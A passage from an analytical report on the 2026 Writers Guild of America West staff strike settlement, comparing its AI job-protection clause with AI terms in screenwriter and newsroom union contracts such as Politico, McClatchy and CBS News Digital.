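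The staff union doesn't list its proposed limits on transfers and changes of duties either. It wanted the Guild to show just cause before moving anyone to another job against their will, and to pay an extra 5% to people doing work above their classification. The Guild said its jobs overlapped too much for this to work and that it needed to move people to busy departments.

The two sides had little left to settle on discipline. They had agreed on just cause in December. In February the staff union complained that employees could take only the most severe punishments to arbitration, but by 11 March the Guild was offering arbitration for written warnings and anything more severe. Employees could file a grievance about a verbal warning but not take it to an arbitrator.

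The two sides still disagreed about time limits. The staff union wanted the Guild to impose any discipline within 20 workdays of finishing an investigation. The Guild would promise only to act in a timely way, and complained that missing the deadline would prevent it from disciplining an employee at all. The draft doesn't specify this consequence, though an arbitrator might well have imposed it. The staff union also wanted warnings to expire after two years if the employee had no related problem in that time. The union's list of gains includes progressive discipline (moving in steps from warnings to heavier penalties) but neither time limit.

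### The three dismissed employees

The staff union softened its demand for the three people whom the Guild had dismissed in 2025. According to the Guild, the union was demanding their reinstatement on 11 March. In the draft of 26 March, the union asked only for an arbitrator to decide whether the Guild had just cause for each dismissal. It also agreed that the Guild would not lose a case merely because it had skipped a verbal warning. The union would have had ten business days after ratification to demand arbitration.

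The disagreement was narrower than it looked, because the Guild had earlier offered arbitration for the two people dismissed in November. The offer left out the first employee, whom the Guild had dismissed before it recognized the staff union. No just-cause rule existed then, and the Guild could fairly object to an arbitrator applying a standard it hadn't yet accepted. The staff union could reply that this case was the one most closely connected with the organizing drive. That may be why the union rejected the offer, but it hasn't publicly explained its decision.

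Arbitration would have been valuable to all three. The labor board can order an employer to reinstate someone it fired for union activity, but it doesn't decide whether a dismissal was fair in other respects. An employee fired for a trivial mistake could lose at the board but win before an arbitrator.

On 28 April the Guild still listed arbitration of the three cases among the demands it rejected. Neither side mentioned the cases when announcing the deal, and neither appears to have said since whether the deal covers them. The staff union would probably have publicized winning arbitration, so it most likely dropped the demand or settled the cases privately. If it dropped the demand without a settlement, the three employees still had their charges at the labor board.

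### What the last weeks of the strike changed

The Guild's offers on wages, promotions and layoffs seem to have been the same on 28 April as on 11 March. Its two summaries list the same raises, salary ranges and longevity increases. The main improvement was a higher contribution to the health fund, but the Guild had already promised in March to match whatever the studios agreed to pay.

In the last ten days, the staff won changes to seniority in layoffs and the wording of the no-strike clause, along with a slightly more generous way of counting longevity. Their longevity increases were also backdated to 1 January, whereas the Guild had offered them from ratification. The new floor's start date of August 2025 may have been another late concession, since the Guild's April summary doesn't give a date.

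The average striker lost about $12,000 in wages and some health coverage in the eight weeks after 11 March, and gained very little extra pay in return. This fits the reasons the staff union gave TheWrap for rejecting the March offer, which were mostly about job security and seniority. The staff won some of the job security they wanted, but its monetary value is hard to estimate because it depends on whether the Guild ever lays anyone off.

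### Judgments of the deal

The staff union's bargaining committee credited the terms on layoffs and strikes to three months of unity. Its list of gains is accurate as far as outsiders can check, but it doesn't separate what the strike won from what the Guild had already offered, which included the pay floor, the just-cause rule and the protection of positions from AI.

The Guild said little about the deal, but in March it had told writers that even its previous offer contained pay and protections "among the best for any union staff in Los Angeles". Staff would also get the larger health contributions without giving up any of their raises, while writers were diverting 1.5% of their minimum pay to the health fund in the first year of their new contract.

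The harshest public criticism came from the left and concerned the March draft rather than the final deal. WSWS's *Writers Guild of America West staff union moves to shut down strike* calls the staff union's offer to go to arbitration "cowardly and reactionary" and the no-strike clause a straitjacket. It contrasts the proposed salaries with the roughly $683,000 a year it says Ellen Stutzman earned, and argues that the staff union's pay demands differed only slightly from the Guild's offer.

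That last argument is wrong because it compares the floors and general raises but ignores the nine-step scale, where most of the money was. The criticism seems to fit later events better, since the staff union gave up its scale and accepted the Guild's general raises. The union had also wanted the Guild to match retirement savings of up to 5% of salary, but settled for the existing 2.5%, a difference of $2,000 a year for someone earning $80,000. But WSWS expected the March draft to end the strike on management's terms. Instead, the staff stayed out for six more weeks and won changes to an offer the Guild had called final.

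## How other unions' AI terms compare

The Guild's staff have a firmer promise about AI and jobs than the screenwriters they work for, but the screenwriters have more say over whether they use AI. Newsroom unions have won both kinds of terms. They have also gone on strike partly over AI and taken an employer to arbitration, so most of the evidence on how these clauses work comes from journalism.

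### The screenwriters' contract

The writers' 2023 contract doesn't forbid studios from generating scripts with AI, but it removes much of the financial reason to. The minimum fee for an original screenplay on a high-budget film was just over $160,000, and a rewrite paid a little over a quarter of that, according to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024). Writers feared that studios would generate a poor first draft and then hire someone to fix it at the rewrite rate.

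The contract prevents this by not counting AI text as "literary material", its term for the scripts and treatments it covers. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated script must disclose where it came from and pay the writer as the script's first writer, according to WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI text can't reduce the writer's credit, which affects later residuals. It also can't disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which let the creator of an original story share in uses such as sequels. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require them to.

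In *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, Reynolds points out a gap in the rules on AI drafts. The rules apply only to material that nobody has published or exploited. Read literally, they would let a studio publish an AI-generated story and then pay a writer the lower rate to adapt it.

According to Fortune (2023), the studios had wanted to put off discussing AI until 2026, and the 2023 deal left them free to train AI systems on scripts they owned. The writers reserved only the right to argue that such training broke the contract or the law.

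In 2026 the writers kept these rules and added one on training data. The agreement (WGA, 2026) requires a studio to notify the Guild in writing if it licenses covered scripts to train generative AI. This applies only if an unaffiliated company pays the studio and the AI is a commercial product, open to the public, that creates new material. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any". These terms require only a notice and a meeting, though Adamson's summary of the deal calls them "licensing requirements". The studio doesn't need the writers' consent and doesn't have to offer them payment.

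The new rule also doesn't apply to a studio that trains a private system on its own scripts. In 2024, Brookings described the fear that the owner of a long-running, formulaic series could train a model on old episodes and have it draft new ones. The Guild can ask about such plans at the AI meetings it may request twice a year, but it can't stop them.

None of this covers the Guild's office staff. The contract is between the two writers' guilds and the studios and networks, and it applies to writers whom those companies hire or whose scripts they buy. The Guild is a party to it as a union, not as an employer. Most of its AI rules wouldn't help office staff anyway. For example, the rule that AI can't be a credited writer doesn't help a residuals coordinator, whose letters to studios earn no screen credit.

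The staff clause seems to borrow its definitions from the writers' 2023 contract. Reynolds notes that the contract sets apart "traditional AI", including technologies that perform operational and analytical functions, in almost the same words. The exclusion does less harm in a contract about scripts, because writing a script is neither an operational nor an analytical function.

The Guild left the writers' right to refuse AI out of the staff clause. But it tells writers to refuse if a company asks to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, because a transcript amounts to free written work.

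The writers' contract doesn't guarantee that AI won't reduce the number of writing jobs. The closest protection is a staffing rule that requires studios to keep at least two writers from the writers' room, in addition to the showrunner, employed during production on many high-budget streaming series. The Guild can enforce this minimum without proving why a studio hired too few people, whereas the staff clause specifies no number and applies only if AI caused the reduction.

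### Promises about newsroom jobs

The closest newsroom equivalent to the staff's guarantee is a ban on layoffs caused by AI. In 2024, journalists at Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and PC Mag, won the first such ban in a contract negotiated by the NewsGuild, a national journalists' union. The contract also ruled out pay cuts caused by generative AI. According to Nieman Lab, the talks shifted in the journalists' favor after they authorized a walkout during Amazon's Prime Day sale, when their sites get heavy traffic.

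The 2025 contract at CBS News Digital, which WGA East negotiated, allows AI layoffs but makes them more expensive. Like the CBS News 24/7 contract, it gives anyone laid off because of generative AI one and a half times the normal severance, according to TheWrap's *WGAE Members at CBS News Digital Ratify First Union Contract*. Normal severance is two weeks' pay for each year of service, with a minimum of eight weeks, so someone with ten years' service would get 30 weeks' pay instead of 20. The contract covers the unit's 46 employees for three years, and the vote to ratify it was unanimous.

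The additional ten weeks' pay would help the employee but do little to deter CBS from replacing that person with software, since CBS would recover the money in ten weeks of saved salary, not counting the cost of the software. The extra pay would also give CBS a reason to call the layoff an ordinary budget cut.

Journalists at *The Seattle Times* picketed at lunchtime on 30 September 2026 to demand a guarantee that AI won't replace any newsroom job (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). The company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but the union said this left out copy editors and photographers, among others. The two sides don't appear to have announced an agreement since. The Guild had offered its staff a broader promise than the newspaper's before they walked out, covering every position in the unit.

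ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, refused to make such a promise. Its roughly 150 union employees had been negotiating a first contract since late 2023, and in April 2026 they walked out for 24 hours. They wanted restrictions on replacing jobs with AI, seniority rules for layoffs, and raises, according to TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*. Two days before the walkout, their union had filed a labor board charge accusing management of imposing an AI policy without bargaining. Management replied that it had never laid anyone off and that it was too early to know how AI would affect the work.

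According to Poynter, the union accepted that there had been no layoffs but wanted a system because it expected AI to make layoffs more likely. The Guild's staff could have made the same argument for their seniority demands.

ProPublica's employees ratified a four-year contract in July. NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* lists a requirement to maintain an AI policy that commits to transparency and human involvement, and a committee where employees can raise technology issues. Laid-off employees stay on a recall list for 14 months, two months longer than at the Writers Guild. The listed gains include neither a ban on AI layoffs nor a seniority rule, so the union probably gave up both.

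### Human review at McClatchy

The dispute at McClatchy, a national newspaper chain, was more about who controls the journalism. In one early test, the company used AI to repackage a Tacoma reporter's story about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar. The AI subtly rewrote whole paragraphs and dropped the local detail, and the staff learned of it only after publication, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

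By January 2026, McClatchy had agreed with its Idaho union that AI would not interview sources or request public records. The union also wanted a ban on deepfakes, an ethics policy written into the contract and a rule on correcting AI errors. Its central demand was that people direct anything generative AI created and review it before publication. McClatchy crossed that sentence out of the draft and suggested limiting the rule to content that AI "substantially" created, which would have left room to argue over whether the rule covered summaries and rewritten paragraphs.

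On 26 May, journalists at *The Idaho Statesman* and four Washington newspapers struck for a day over pay, AI and alleged unfair labor practices. The Washington papers had 31 union employees, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026). McClatchy was offering a 2% raise. The strikers cited an AI-generated story that wrongly reported the closure of a local brewery, according to CWA's *Newspaper Guild Members Hold One-Day ULP Strike*.

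A month later they ratified three-year contracts with raises of 7.2% to 15.5%, according to Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026). McClatchy may not use AI to replace staff or cut their pay or hours. AI can't do union members' work "without their direct control", according to Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026). The company must tell readers when it uses AI and may not use it to impersonate journalists, according to KNKX (2026).

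As written, these terms are better than those the Guild's staff have. The staff clause protects the number of positions, while the McClatchy ban also protects pay and hours. The Guild could let software send a claim to a studio without anyone reading it first, as long as the Guild met its notice and bargaining duties and cut no positions.

### Monitoring and revenue

Few of these contracts address the use of AI to evaluate employees, the issue that divided the Guild and its staff the longest. The McClatchy contract comes closest by banning mandatory production quotas in performance reviews. Managers could still count stories or page views, but they would find it harder to punish someone for missing a fixed target.

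*New York Times* management made proposals on AI in performance reviews and promised not to create digital replicas of journalists without their consent, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). But on 27 April, management rejected or changed most of the union's other AI terms, including a share of the money from licensing journalism to AI companies and a rule requiring human oversight of every use of AI.

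The newspaper's own principles already required human guidance and review. Managers didn't want the rule in a contract because they thought they needed flexibility as the technology changed. That is understandable, but that flexibility is also why unions want the rule in a contract, since an employer can rewrite its own policy at any time. If an employer breaches a contract, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator.

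Revenue sharing matters less to the Guild's staff because they don't write scripts or articles that an AI company would likely license. Even the screenwriters, whose work is far more valuable as training data, have won only the right to discuss payment.

### The Politico ruling

The clearest test of a 60-day notice rule comes from Politico. Its journalists' first contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give that notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

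The case concerned two tools, Live Summaries and Report-Builder. Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). Report-Builder went live in March 2025 and generated policy reports for paying subscribers. Its output included invented lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist and a claim that *Roe v. Wade* was still the law.

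The arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract with both tools. It gave the union no notice or chance to bargain and published the material without human editing, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The main public account of the decision comes from the union's press releases, which may omit findings that favored Politico.

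The ruling didn't settle what Politico had to do next. The two sides negotiated for months, and in May 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

For the Guild's staff, the case suggests that an employer that ignores a notice rule will probably lose. Politico lost even though the Live Summaries ran outside its normal publishing system. A Guild manager who had an outside supplier send AI-written letters therefore couldn't safely assume that the tool didn't concern the residuals staff. Other arbitrators don't have to follow the decision, but they may find it persuasive because there are few like it.

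The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024 and got a ruling 15 months later, on 26 November 2025. The remedy took about six more months. Report-Builder launched during this process, and Politico agreed to close it about 14 months later. Sixty days' notice is valuable mainly when an employer gives it, because otherwise the union may spend well over a year arguing about a tool that people are already using.

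The result might also have been weaker under the Guild's clause. Politico had broken a rule on human oversight as well as the notice rule, so waiting 60 days and holding meetings would not have been enough to make the tools acceptable. The staff clause has no oversight rule. If the Guild skipped the notice, an arbitrator might order it to give notice and bargain, but the Guild could then reintroduce the same tool unless the tool reduced positions.

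### The case that the clauses work

A few paragraphs in a union contract led Politico to withdraw two products. McClatchy offers another comparison because it used one tool under different contracts. The tool, a "content scaling agent" built on Anthropic's Claude, repackages reporters' stories for particular audiences.

A McClatchy executive had said the company would use reporters' bylines on AI-generated content where no contract prevented it. In spring 2026, a reporter's name could appear on a story produced with McClatchy's AI tool at the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which had no union, along with a note about AI assistance. At *The Sacramento Bee*, a contract ratified in February let reporters withhold their bylines. The editor met union leaders on 1 April and confirmed that the paper would not put reporters' names on the tool's stories, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists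 Revolt Against AI*. The contract kept reporters' names off those stories but didn't stop the *Bee* from using the tool.

The Pennsylvania journalists unionized and won a byline rule of their own in August. That supports the argument that early contracts matter beyond the workplaces they cover. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told Columbia Journalism Review that if contracts without a say over AI become normal, they will quickly become the standard.

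Brookings similarly concluded from the 2023 writers' strike that workers can bargain over how employers use a technology before it changes their jobs. The writers won that control, but the report came out only months after the deal, too early to show whether the rules had preserved any work.

### The case that they only delay or redirect job losses

In September 2026, about ten weeks after the Northwest contracts were ratified, McClatchy laid off more than ninety union employees at seventeen publications. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* reports that *The Idaho Statesman* lost ten of its twenty-two union members. KIVI-TV reported that the company cut 33% of union jobs across the five papers that had struck in May.

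These papers had one of the strongest AI clauses in American journalism, and it didn't prevent the layoffs. The layoffs don't prove a breach, because McClatchy didn't say that AI would do the work, and a ban on replacing people with AI doesn't oblige a company to keep jobs it says it can't afford. But they expose a weakness in such bans, which is that an employer can cut jobs for financial reasons first and bring in more AI later to cover the missing work. Bryan Clark, a laid-off *Statesman* columnist, said that this would clearly violate the contract and that the union would go to arbitration. The union would still have to show that AI was doing its members' work, and by then those members would have been gone for months.

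Under the *Bee*'s contract, introducing AI can't "directly" lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, a reporter there, said the word left a lot of wiggle room. The company could call the connection indirect if AI summaries brought in readers more cheaply than reporting did and it then cut reporters to save money. The Guild staff's clause doesn't contain that word, which should help the staff union in a similar case.

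AI clauses can also lead employers to shift their use of AI to places where employees have less protection. McClatchy's newsrooms bargain separately, and the company treats bylines differently among them, which suggests that it adjusts its use of AI to each contract. Most journalists have no union contract. Only about one in six at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review.

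Employers make a different objection, that a multiyear promise is unwise when the technology changes so quickly. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that a contract wasn't a useful place for explicit guarantees. This is a fair argument against detailed rules on particular tools, because those rules could soon be out of date. It's less convincing against a promise about jobs, because an employer can decide whether to dismiss people because of AI without predicting what AI will do.

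So far, there is much better evidence that contract clauses can control how employers introduce and label AI than that they save jobs. No arbitrator appears to have ruled publicly on a guarantee like the staff's.

The table compares the main terms. "None reported" means that the union's public summary, or press coverage of the contract, mentions no such term.

| Contract | Job losses | Notice of new AI | Human control | Performance reviews |
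|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guild staff, 2026 | AI may not reduce the number of positions | 60 days for tools that affect working conditions | None | No limit on AI |
| Screenwriters, 2023 and 2026 | No AI guarantee; separate staffing minimums on some series | Notice of some training licenses; meetings twice a year on request | AI can't be a writer; companies can't require its use | None reported |
| Politico, 2024 | Bargaining before AI that could lead to layoffs | 60 days for tools that materially affect job duties | Required for AI in newsgathering | None reported |
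| CBS News Digital, 2025 | 1.5 times normal severance | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| McClatchy Northwest, 2026 | AI may not replace staff or cut pay or hours | None reported | AI can do members' work only under their direct control | No mandatory production quotas |
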